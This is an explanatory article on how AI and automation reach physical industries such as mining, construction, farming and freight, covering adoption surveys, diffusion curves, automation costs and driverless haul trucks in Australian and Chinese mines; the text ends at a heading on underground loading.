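# AI and the automation of physical work: which industries and regions it reaches first

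## Automation, diffusion and displacement explained

Artificial intelligence (AI) now steers trucks, sorts parcels and guides robot arms, so it affects employment in physical work as well as in offices. Physical work is work whose product depends on moving, shaping or handling things, as in mining, construction, freight, warehousing and manufacturing. These industries employ hundreds of millions of people and differ greatly in how much digital technology they use. Will AI-driven job losses come early, late or not at all in the industries that use little?

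Job losses may come late, because software needs data and connected equipment, and a firm that keeps its records on paper has to acquire both before it can automate much. They may come early, because a machine can have its own sensors and computers, and then the wages a firm pays matter much more than the state of its records. They may never come where labour is cheap, or where the work changes so much from day to day that no machine earns back its price. Choosing between these possibilities requires a few ideas from economics and clear distinctions between terms that people often use interchangeably.

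### Five words that people mix up

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a person did before. Digitisation is the extent to which an industry's records, equipment and workers' tasks run on digital data and software. Either can happen without the other. If a car park attendant who collects money and notes each car in a ledger switches to a tablet, the business is more digitised, but the attendant still collects the money. If the owner of a car park with no digital systems installs a coin-operated barrier that has no software, the barrier automates the attendant's main task without digitising anything.

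Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. For example, an estimate that barriers could do 80% of car park attendants' tasks is a measure of exposure. Adoption begins when a car park owner installs a barrier and uses it. The adoption rate is the share of firms that use a technology at all or, when weighted by employment, the share of workers whose employers use it. Intensity of use is the share of work that an adopting firm or country does with the technology. A chain with a barrier at one of its fifty sites counts as an adopter, but its intensity of use is very low.

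Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs to machines. The obvious case is a car park attendant who loses their job to a machine. Displacement is less visible when a growing car park doesn't hire the second attendant it would once have needed. This is called avoided hiring, where output grows without extra workers and nobody is dismissed.

These quantities can differ widely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, compared them for the United States in March 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but the company's measure of actual use covered only 33%. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen detectably among the most exposed workers relative to workers with no exposure. People aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this estimate was barely statistically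 significant. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers, scored zero on the measure of actual use. But that measure covers only language models, mostly Anthropic's own. It excludes other technology, such as dishwashing machines, so low scores for physical occupations are weak evidence about robots.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Machines seldom take over a whole job at once, because a job consists of many tasks. O*NET's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 29 tasks. Three consist of driving: hauling the load, manoeuvring into a loading position and going to weigh stations. The others include checking documents, inspecting cargo, coupling trailers, collecting signatures, changing tyres at the roadside and giving water to livestock. Driving gets an importance score of 87, below the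 91 for checking the load's paperwork. The list doesn't show how long each task takes, and driving surely fills most of the day, but a company whose truck drives itself still has to find someone to do the other tasks.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard account of what happens when machines take over some tasks. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 essay by Gans, summarises their 2019 paper. Machines displace labour from the tasks they take over, so each unit of output needs fewer hours of human work. Output also becomes cheaper, and if customers buy more as a result, demand for people in the remaining tasks rises. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives drone pilots as an example.

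Whether employment falls depends on the sizes of these effects, and demand has to grow a lot to make up for displacement. If a machine takes over 40% of the human hours in each delivery, deliveries must rise by two thirds for a haulier to need as many staff as before. Demand can grow that much in some markets when prices drop, but not in those where customers already buy about all they want.

New tasks have mattered a great deal in the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten Americans at work in 2018 had a job title unknown in 1940. The paper itself focuses on timing. In 84 US industries between 1978 and 1998, established firms lost employment fastest in the industries most exposed to automation, and this shortfall was already clear by 1982. Growth at newer firms seems to have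 made up part of it later, but by 1998 the margin of error was larger than the estimate. In the paper's model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6%, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of one percent. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company, and the model's results depend on its assumptions, but the historical findings rest on census data. National totals also don't show whether the new work goes to the people or towns that lost the old work.

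The effect of automation on a job also depends on how easily its tasks can be separated. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". If a firm can cheaply split off a task, automating it shrinks the job; otherwise the machine helps the worker, who stays. By that reasoning, a trucker hauling sealed trailers between two depots has a weak bundle, since depot staff could do the coupling and inspections, while one hauling cattle has a stronger one. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that in jobs where one bad step spoils the whole product, automating some tasks leaves the worker more time for the others, which changes what the firm would gain by automating those too. Adding up exposed tasks one by one misses this and can overstate how many jobs will be lost.

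### When a machine pays for itself

That a machine can do a task does not make it worth buying. Roughly, a firm automates when

yearly cost of the machine < number of workers saved × yearly cost of each worker

The left-hand side includes the purchase price spread over the machine's life, along with energy, repairs and the pay of whoever supervises it.

A hypothetical kit makes a vehicle driverless for a total of $200,000 a year. A vehicle that runs day and night, 168 hours a week, needs four drivers working 42 hours each. If each driver costs $120,000 a year, the four cost $480,000, and the kit saves the owner $280,000. On a vehicle that runs a single shift with one driver, who costs $50,000, the same kit would lose $150,000 a year. Whether the kit saves money depends on both wages and the number of shifts. One driver at $120,000 would still cost less than the kit, and four at $50,000 would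 cost the same.

Automating a vehicle saves no labour costs if it needs its own supervisor day and night at a driver's pay. The saving depends on one person supervising many vehicles, often from a remote operations centre, a control room that may be in a distant city. It also helps if the vehicles work on a controlled site, where the owner decides who and what may enter and can rearrange the place to suit machines. Digitisation affects this calculation only through the machine's cost, since a kit is cheaper to install where good maps, networks and equipment data already exist. A poorly digitised firm with four highly paid drivers per vehicle may therefore have more reason to automate than a well digitised firm with one low-paid driver per vehicle.

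The same logic holds for software. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when the total cost of computing, including retries, and human review and correction is no more than the cost of having a person do the task. If review and correction take a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand, the computing can cost at most three quarters of the wages for that task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes how more tasks pass to machines as AI improves or equipment gets cheaper.

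Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how far cost limits automation by computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 US occupations that such software could in principle help with, used a survey of 3,778 experts to establish the accuracy required, and calculated what that accuracy would cost. A firm building its own system would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks. The main reason is that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to automate part of a task and leave the difficult remainder to people. The share rises sharply if one supplier develops a system and sells it to every firm with the same task, because many users then share the development cost. The 11% applies only to computer vision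 systems that firms build for themselves at the prices studied, and cheaper computing would raise it.

### How a technology spreads

Firms that would gain from a machine buy it in different years. Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time among firms, industries, regions and countries. The classic study of it is about hybrid corn, which is bred by crossing inbred parent lines. American farmers began replacing older varieties with it in the 1930s, and Griliches (1957) asked in *Hybrid Corn* why some places switched much earlier and more fully than others. In nearly all of the 31 states and 132 smaller districts he studied, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and then levelling off. In Iowa, the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

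Such an S-curve has a start, a speed and a ceiling. Griliches dated an area's start to the year hybrids reached 10% of its corn land. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) puts that year at 1936 for parts of Iowa and after 1948 for parts of Alabama and Georgia. Hybrids ended up on close to 100% of corn land in most of the Corn Belt. They were heading for 70 to 80% in the South and had stopped at 30 to 60% on the dry western edges of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas.

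Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in all three. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to use it to develop a suitable variety for each locality. Seed companies went first to districts that grew a lot of corn, where they expected to sell the most. The South got hybrids later, partly for that reason and partly because its public research stations produced few useful ones until the mid-1940s. This delay is an adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place or industry. Lags between countries can be far longer. Once the seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that had produced 20. The ceiling on adoption was low where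 many farmers would have lost money by switching.

Griliches claimed only that profitability explained the differences in speed and ceiling "at least in part", and he admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, disputed that the first hybrids had any clear economic advantage. The yield figures that Griliches cited came from later years. Sutch credited the early uptake to a publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Then, in the drought of 1936, farmers saw that one of the hybrids could survive dry weather, and the resulting sales paid for research into varieties that did better in ordinary years too. If Sutch is right, profit was partly a result of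 adoption as well as a cause of it, and a drought or a campaign can bring the start of adoption forward by years. This weakens Griliches's account of how the spread began in Iowa more than his explanation of why Alabama and western Kansas differed from it.

The curve itself has a simple formula:

share = ceiling / (1 + exp(−rate × (year − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the year in which the share reaches half its ceiling, so an industry that starts later has a later midpoint. The rate sets how fast the share rises. With a ceiling of 80%, a rate of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10, the share in year 10 is 40%. If the midpoint moves to year 16 and nothing else changes, the share in year 10 is 3.8%, so a six-year delay appears as a roughly tenfold difference in that year. The table follows these two invented industries and a third that starts at the same time as the first but has a ceiling of only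 7.6%.

| Share using the technology | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 16 | Year 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint year 10, ceiling 80% | 3.8% | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Midpoint year 16, ceiling 80% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 40% | 76% |
| Midpoint year 10, ceiling 7.6% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.6% |

The last two industries are both at 3.8% in year 10, but twelve years later one has reached 76% and the other is still below 8%. Someone surveying them in year 10 could tell them apart only by finding out why the share was low. Suppliers might not yet have adapted the machines to the industry, as with seed for Alabama, or the machines might be profitable for only a few of its firms, as on the dry land of western Kansas.

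## Which industries are least digitised

Construction and agriculture come at or near the bottom of almost every ranking of industries by use of digital technology. Transport is usually in the lower half and manufacturing above it, while mining's position depends on the measure. Much of what researchers counted for these rankings happens in offices, so, depending on the ranking, a low position may not mean that an industry will automate late, although people often infer this.

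### Scoring a whole industry

The best-known ranking appeared in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital America* (2015), the first major attempt to measure digitisation sector by sector across the US economy. It combined 27 indicators, which the researchers described in Harvard Business Review's *Which industries are the most digital*. Some measured digital assets, including spending on hardware, software, data and IT services, and how far firms had connected their buildings, vehicles and equipment. Others measured usage, such as digital payments, online marketing and software for dealing with customers and suppliers. For the remaining indicators, which covered workers, the researchers searched more than 12,000 task descriptions for those involving digital technology, estimated how many people worked in technology occupations that had not existed 25 years earlier, and calculated digital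 spending per worker.

Agriculture was the least digitised of the 22 sectors, followed by construction. Mining ranked near the middle, as did transport and warehousing. Technology companies were the most digitised, closely followed by media, finance and professional services. The lagging sectors were less than 15% as digitised as the leaders, and the gap was widest on the indicators about workers.

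Two industries can get the same digitisation score for different reasons. Suppose the score is the average of marks out of 100 for assets, usage and workers. Quarrying firms with connected trucks, few customers and little office work might get 70, 10 and 10, which averages 30. Estate agents who do everything on tablets but own no machinery might get 10, 40 and 40, which also averages 30. The difference would matter a great deal to a company selling driverless vehicles, because only the quarrying firms use trucks.

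The choice of indicators also puts physical industries at a disadvantage. Online marketing raises an industry's score, but a quarry that sells to a dozen builders hardly needs it. Spending per worker rises when an industry sheds workers, even if its total spending stays the same. McKinsey also put the US economy at only 18% of its "digital potential", which it defined as the highest usage in the leading sectors. This assumes that a roofing firm could benefit from as much software as a bank.

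The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses broader groups. Its classification, *A Taxonomy of Digital Intensive Sectors* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2018), sorts 36 sectors into four levels of digital intensity, based on investment in computing equipment and software, purchases of digital goods and services from other firms, robots per employee, the share of computing specialists among staff, and online sales. For 2013 to 2015, the lowest group included agriculture, mining, construction, transport and storage, and food manufacturing. Makers of cars and other transport equipment were in the highest group, with banks and telecommunications firms. An average for all manufacturing therefore describes few actual factories. Because the OECD counts robots, its groups reflect physical automation more closely than McKinsey's index does, but the robot count leaves out driverless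 mining trucks and automatic cranes, which aren't classed as industrial robots.

Each year Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20% of them used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was above 60% in information and communication and lowest in construction, at about 10%. The survey doesn't cover farms or mines, so it doesn't show how they rank.

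### AI use by industry and firm size

The most frequent figures come from the US Census Bureau, which has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees and sends its questions to a sixth of them every two weeks. Between November 2025 and February 2026 it added a longer set of questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses replies from roughly 117,000 businesses, about 10% of those asked. The bureau weights the replies to make them representative, but weights can't fully correct for any tendency of firms interested in AI to respond more often.

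The researchers found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The share of workers is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment. By early October 2026, about 41% of firms that size were using AI. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the share was between 21 and 24%, according to averages that Willison (2026) calculated from Census Bureau data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen.

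AI use varies more by industry than by firm size. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that in the longer survey nearly 40% of firms in information and professional services used AI, compared with about 12% in manufacturing and under 10% in agriculture, transportation and construction. Mining was also among the three lowest sectors in 2025, according to the economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). The ranking has changed little since the bureau began asking about AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported the lowest use in construction and agriculture, at 1.4%, and the highest in information, at 18.1%.

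| Industry | McKinsey index, 2015 | OECD group, 2013–15 | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Last of 22 sectors | Low | Under 10%, farms left out |
| Construction | Second to last | Low | Under 10% |
| Transport and warehousing | Near the middle | Low | Under 10% |
| Mining | Near the middle | Low | Among the three lowest sectors in 2025 |
| Manufacturing | Upper half | Low to high, by branch | About 12% |

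Two of the U.S. Census Bureau's rules distort the last column. The bureau excludes farms, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), so its agriculture figure covers businesses such as forestry, fishing and services sold to farmers. To avoid double counting, it also excludes companies that operate in several sectors from every sector's figure. A retailer that runs its own warehouses would count towards the national total but not towards warehousing. Companies that big are among the most likely to own automatic machinery.

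### What counts as using AI

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", wording it chose to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group pointed out that the national figure was 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Most of that increase must come from the new wording, so the figures before and after the change don't form a single trend.

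The break does show where firms use AI. In manufacturing the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, by Allen's calculation, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12.2%. In professional services it rose by only 47%. Unless many factories adopted AI that autumn, around six in ten of the manufacturers now counted as users have no AI in production. The answers about particular functions are consistent with this. Among firms using AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development and 41% for IT, while Bonney and colleagues found that production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses.

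A builder who drafts emails to clients with a chatbot therefore counts as an adopter, although nothing has changed on the building site. Another builder may rent an excavator whose software recognises obstacles and stops the arm, yet believe that the firm uses no AI. Bonney and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper that firms could rely on AI inside other companies' systems without knowing it. This probably matters little for office work, since people know when they are using a chatbot. But firms in mining, freight and construction get much of their automation built into machines, so a low adoption figure in those industries is weak evidence that they have little automation.

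The bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026 to comply with a presidential executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence" and explains that this used to be called AI. Its new examples include computer vision for quality control, a factory use missing from the old list. The change has had no visible effect on the national figure so far. According to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the figure was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, the last under the old wording, then 24.2%, and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November.

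Even surveys that seem to measure the same thing disagree widely. A November 2025 survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that used AI, more than double the Census Bureau's 32%. Allen suggests that the bureau's respondents may have counted only substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. Any of these rates should be quoted with the survey question that produced it.

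### Reported effects on jobs

The longer Census survey also included a question on whether AI had changed a business's total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change. Only businesses that used AI answered this question, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. About four in every thousand of all US firms therefore reported that AI had reduced their staff.

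This is good evidence that few firms were cutting jobs because of AI in early 2026, but it can't establish how many jobs were involved, because a company that cut 5,000 posts counts the same as one that cut a single post. A haulier that avoided hiring while carrying more freight would probably report no change. A mine with self-driving trucks might not mention them, for the same reason the builder didn't mention the excavator.

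Small changes in tasks are more common than changes in headcount. About 10% of AI-using firms said AI had taken over a task from an employee, and 16% said it had replaced software or equipment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in adapting their operations to it. After controlling for these factors, it found no significant link between job cuts and workers' own use of AI for their tasks. These are correlations, but they suggest that counting chatbot users is a poor way to find the firms where jobs are at risk.

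Data from before chatbots are also inconclusive. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, which TechInformed summarised, compared industries by the reasons their firms gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018. Industries where firms more often aimed to automate labour went on to use more capital, but labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly compared with other industries. The researchers warned that limited detail in the data made some results fragile.

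### Farming mechanised without computers

Agriculture came last in McKinsey's ranking, yet machines had removed most of its jobs in rich countries long before anyone compiled the index. In *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005), Dimitri, Effland and Conklin of the US Department of Agriculture traced the share of American workers employed in farming:

| 1900 | 1930 | 1945 | 1970 | 2000 |
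|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 21.5% | 16% | 4% | 1.9% |

Part of this decline reflects growth in other industries, but the number of farm workers also fell. The department's figures, which include farmers, their families and hired hands, show a drop from 9.9 million in 1950 to 3.2 million in 1990.

American farmers owned about 920,000 tractors in 1930 and 2.4 million in 1945. The tractors contained no software, and a farmer who kept accounts in a notebook could buy one. The manufacturer had already done the engineering, so the farmer needed money or credit, fuel, and enough land for the saving in labour and horses to cover the price. A digitisation index would not have measured any of this, because farms had almost no digital technology to count.

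Machines weren't the only reason farm employment fell. Better seed and fertiliser raised yields, but people buy only so much food however cheap it gets, so demand grew too slowly to keep everyone employed. Better-paid work in towns also drew people off the land, which gave the remaining farmers more reason to buy machines. Even so, US farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021 while the workforce shrank, which would not have been possible by hand.

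The history of farming shows that an industry with little digital technology can still be automated. Such an industry won't necessarily automate early or quickly, since the decline in the table took most of a century. Unlike a tractor, some software also depends on a firm's own records.

Farming ranks low today partly because the figures count farms rather than farmland. In 2023 only 27% of US farms used precision agriculture, which means managing crops or livestock with detailed digital data, according to the Department of Agriculture. Yet by the late 2010s farmers were using automatic steering on more than half the land planted with major crops such as corn and soybeans. Large farms buy most of this equipment and work most of the land. Large firms have a similar effect on the rate of AI use, which is higher when firms are weighted by employment than when each firm counts equally.

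### Why firms wait even when automation would pay

Goldschlag shows how slowly equipment can spread. Electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. An American factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, and sixty years later 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots. Some of the rest had no use for robots, but others would have benefited from them and still didn't buy any.

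Small firm size is one reason some industries are less digitised. Suppose a system costs $50,000 to set up, whatever the firm's size, and saves $1,000 per worker a year. A firm with 200 workers recovers the cost in three months, while a firm with five needs ten years. In the United States, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues found in *Who Adopts AI?* that AI adoption in Denmark was associated more with a firm's size, digital infrastructure and educated staff than with its performance. Garbers and Gregory (2026) found in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* that European firms needed basic data skills before they could adopt AI. Both results support the view that poorly digitised firms will be slow to adopt AI, at least where it depends on a firm's own data and staff.

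Firms also delay because they already own equipment that works. If an automatic machine costs $100,000 a year in all, and a new manual one costs $70,000 plus $60,000 for its operator, a factory that needs a new machine saves $30,000 a year by choosing the automatic one. But a factory whose old manual machine still runs may pay only $20,000 a year to maintain it. Keeping that machine and its operator costs $80,000 a year, so the factory does better to wait. It has already paid for the old machine, which may last another twenty years.

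In construction, contracts add a further obstacle, because many separate firms work on one building. A detailed digital model of the building might cost the architect $40,000 to prepare and save ten subcontractors $10,000 each. Together they would gain $60,000, but no subcontractor would pay for the model by itself, and the architect has no reason to make it unless the client or the contract shares out the savings. The next project may involve entirely different firms, which have to negotiate again. Construction's poor productivity record has other causes, but this arrangement makes it harder for anyone to profit from raising productivity.

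Garcia Luna reports that US businesses with no plans to use AI most often say it doesn't apply to their work. About a fifth mention safety concerns, and a similar share say they don't know enough about what AI can do. A bricklayer who says AI doesn't apply may be right, or nobody may have offered a product for that trade yet. In that case the answer could change quickly, as it did for farmers in Alabama once seed companies had bred hybrid corn for their soil.

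Large companies don't always adopt AI quickly either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual filings of America's largest listed companies. They judged that only 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business in 2025, and two thirds of those were technology companies.

### Productivity can fall before it rises

Adopting AI can also lower a firm's measured productivity at first. Syverson calls this pattern a productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it climbs. A firm that buys a new technology has to train staff, redesign procedures and reorganise departments. Accountants record the wages spent on this work, but usually not the better organisation it creates, so the firm appears to produce less for the same effort. Later the reorganised firm produces more, and its productivity looks better than it is because nobody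 counted the earlier investment. Syverson and two co-authors found that the understatement could last well over a decade with other technologies.

The early losses in factories that adopt AI seem to be more than an accounting effect. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. In a simple comparison, productivity fell by about 1.3 percentage points at manufacturers that adopted AI. Firms that expect to benefit tend to adopt first, and correcting for this raised the estimated loss to as much as 60 points. The estimates are too far apart to give a reliable size for the loss, but both show a decline. Profits also fell, and unfinished goods piled up between stages of production, as one would expect if the new systems were disrupting the work itself.

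The losses were concentrated in older businesses. At older plants, about a third of the loss was associated with giving up established routines for managing production. Firms that adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, though this comparison includes only surviving firms. Yu and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery in the profit margins of large listed companies, but no link between AI and revenue per employee.

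The manufacturers in McElheran's study also bought more industrial robots and cut staff in the short run, while AI was still making their production less efficient.

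## Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines

Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, in 2008. A haul truck carries ore from an open pit to a crusher, or waste rock to a dump, then returns for another load. The largest carry well over 300 tonnes. Haul trucks use the same few roads day and night, and an open pit is a controlled site, which helps explain why driverless trucks came into use there years before they did on public roads.

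### How a truck finds its way

Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* describes the working cycle of the company's own trucks. Each truck's control system stores a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling points. Satellite positioning locates the truck on the map, and a wireless network links it to a central controller, which assigns it a route to a shovel. A human usually still operates the shovel, marks on a touch screen where the truck should stop, loads it and releases it. The truck then drives to the crusher or dump, tips its load and receives its next route. Control-room staff watch the whole fleet on screens and talk to people in the pit, but nobody steers the trucks remotely.

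Radar and lasers detect obstacles that aren't on the map. Caterpillar's *How does an autonomous truck see?* (2022) describes the company's lidar, a rotating sensor that fires 64 lasers more than a million times a second and records a point wherever a beam hits something solid. At first, dust made trucks with this sensor stop nearly 200 times a day. Caterpillar says it ended those stops with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples.

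Much of the rest is conventional control: a truck can follow a stored path, keep to a set speed and brake when something blocks its lane using rules that engineers wrote. The dispatch software grew out of a program that mines already used to send human drivers to the right shovel, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* (2018). Newer Chinese systems may depend more on machine learning. Huawei supplies AI algorithms for sensing and for coordinating trucks through the cloud at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, according to World Coal's *World's first fleet of 100 5G-A autonomous electric mining trucks*. But the first fleets in the Pilbara were working long before the recent AI advances that produced chatbots.

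Mines also have to keep people out of the trucks' way. Signs and barricades close off the area where the trucks run, and only trained staff may enter. Their vehicles carry positioning equipment and a screen that shows each truck's planned path. The software draws a safety envelope around every vehicle and gives a warning if two envelopes cross. Every vehicle also has a button that stops the entire driverless fleet.

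These precautions seem to work well, though not perfectly. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived, according to Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*. They also examined 53 incidents that Western Australian mines reported between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, someone drove a manned vehicle into a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In 2014, for example, a driverless truck turned and hit a water cart. Staff had released a new turning loop in the control system without marking it on the ground, and the truck was travelling too fast to stop in time. In ten other incidents, trucks slid on wet roads, sometimes because a water cart had sprayed too much water to keep the dust down.

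Poorly run mines are bad candidates for driverless trucks. Komatsu looks for wide, well-maintained roads, fixed routes and few manned vehicles. "When you automate junk what you get is automatic junk," one of its directors told Equipment World. A mine also needs accurate digital maps and good network coverage, but it can set these up when it introduces the trucks.

### What a mine saves

According to Komatsu, a truck that runs around the clock needs five drivers at a mine where staff fly in for a block of shifts and then fly home. A control room typically has two people on duty, according to Equipment World, and a good controller can supervise up to 30 trucks. If each of the two control room positions also takes five people to fill, a fleet of 30 trucks needs 10 controllers instead of 150 drivers.

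The bank UBS estimated in 2012 that Rio Tinto's iron ore business could save $72 million a year and employ 600 fewer people by automating half its trucks. Brereton, Franks and colleagues (2013) cite this estimate in *Exploring the social dimensions of autonomous and remote operation mining*. That is $120,000 per job, but some of the saving may have come from fuel or tyres, so it is only a rough guide to what a driver cost. At that rate, cutting 140 posts from the fleet of 30 would save $16.8 million a year, or $560,000 per truck. The mine gains if the equipment, the network and the technicians who maintain them cost less than that. If a driver cost only $15,000 a year, the saving would fall to $70,000 per truck, and many mines would do better to keep their drivers.

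Higher productivity can add to the saving, because driverless trucks don't stop for meals or shift changes. Miners typically report gains of 10 to 30%, according to Robarts's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (2025). With a 20% gain, 25 trucks can do the work of 30. The reported gains come from companies that chose to buy the trucks, and perhaps from the mines where the trucks worked best.

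Results from China are more mixed. Sxcoal's *CHN Energy accelerates AGV-carried coal transport at open-pit mines* reports that the state-owned group CHN Energy had 461 driverless vehicles at 12 coal mines, which were on average only 87.3% as efficient as vehicles with drivers. If efficiency here means tonnes moved per truck, the group would need about 115 driverless trucks to replace 100 ordinary ones. Its 18 vehicles in Xinjiang reached 115% efficiency, and the director of Yimin claimed 120% in China Daily's *Green unmanned mining trucks help Inner Mongolia slash emissions*. According to Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans*, the China National Coal Association puts the reduction in operating costs at around 8% in mines that have adopted such systems, a useful saving but one that a poorly performing fleet could cancel.

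### From Australian iron ore to Chinese coal

Few mines followed Rio Tinto at first. Robarts attributes this to high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of combining new systems with old ones, and doubts about the return, particularly at smaller mines. In 2022, 706 of the world's 1,070 driverless haul trucks were in Australia. The large Pilbara companies kept converting their mines. BHP finished converting Jimblebar in 2017 and South Flank in 2023, and more than 90% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are now autonomous, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*.

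Then Chinese coal companies began buying driverless trucks much faster than anyone else. The research firm GlobalData tracks the numbers. Mining Technology published its figures for 2024 and 2025, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives those for the latest year.

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
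| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| All other countries | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |

China accounted for about 95% of the increase in the final year. Australia, with 1,024 trucks in July 2025, remains second. In 2025 GlobalData expected the world total to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed that number within a year. According to The Express Tribune, the China National Coal Association forecast more than 5,000 trucks in China by the end of 2025 and 10,000 in 2026, which was too optimistic, at least by GlobalData's count.

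GlobalData's totals include trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers. Other published figures measure different things. Skillings, a mining trade publication, reports that Komatsu has commissioned 1,000 very large driverless trucks, that the Chinese company EACON has delivered more than 3,000 of various sizes, and that the manufacturer Tonly has an order for 800 in Xinjiang. Adding these figures would count some trucks twice and include others that nobody has built yet.

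Truck size could partly explain why China leads even though its drivers earn less than Australia's. The trucks in Tonly's order are in the 90-tonne class, while Komatsu's most common driverless truck carries 290 tonnes. A mine needs about three of the smaller trucks to do the work of one large truck, and so 15 drivers instead of five. Automating the smaller trucks therefore removes more drivers per tonne, but it pays only if the equipment on each truck is cheaper. Chinese coal mines also run very large fleets, such as the 420 driverless trucks at the Baishihu mine, so they can spread the cost of a network and control room over more trucks. Because of the difference in truck size, counting trucks overstates China's share of the rock that driverless trucks move.

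Retrofitting could bring the technology to smaller and older mines. Hancock Iron Ore converted all 78 trucks at its Roy Hill mine in Western Australia, a mix of Caterpillar and Hitachi models. By November 2026 they had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The technology is also spreading to quarries, and Heidelberg Materials plans to automate more than 100 trucks at its sites. But only 4.2% of the world's trucks, surface drills and underground loaders were autonomous, remotely operated or ready for autonomy in late 2025.

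### Loading ore underground

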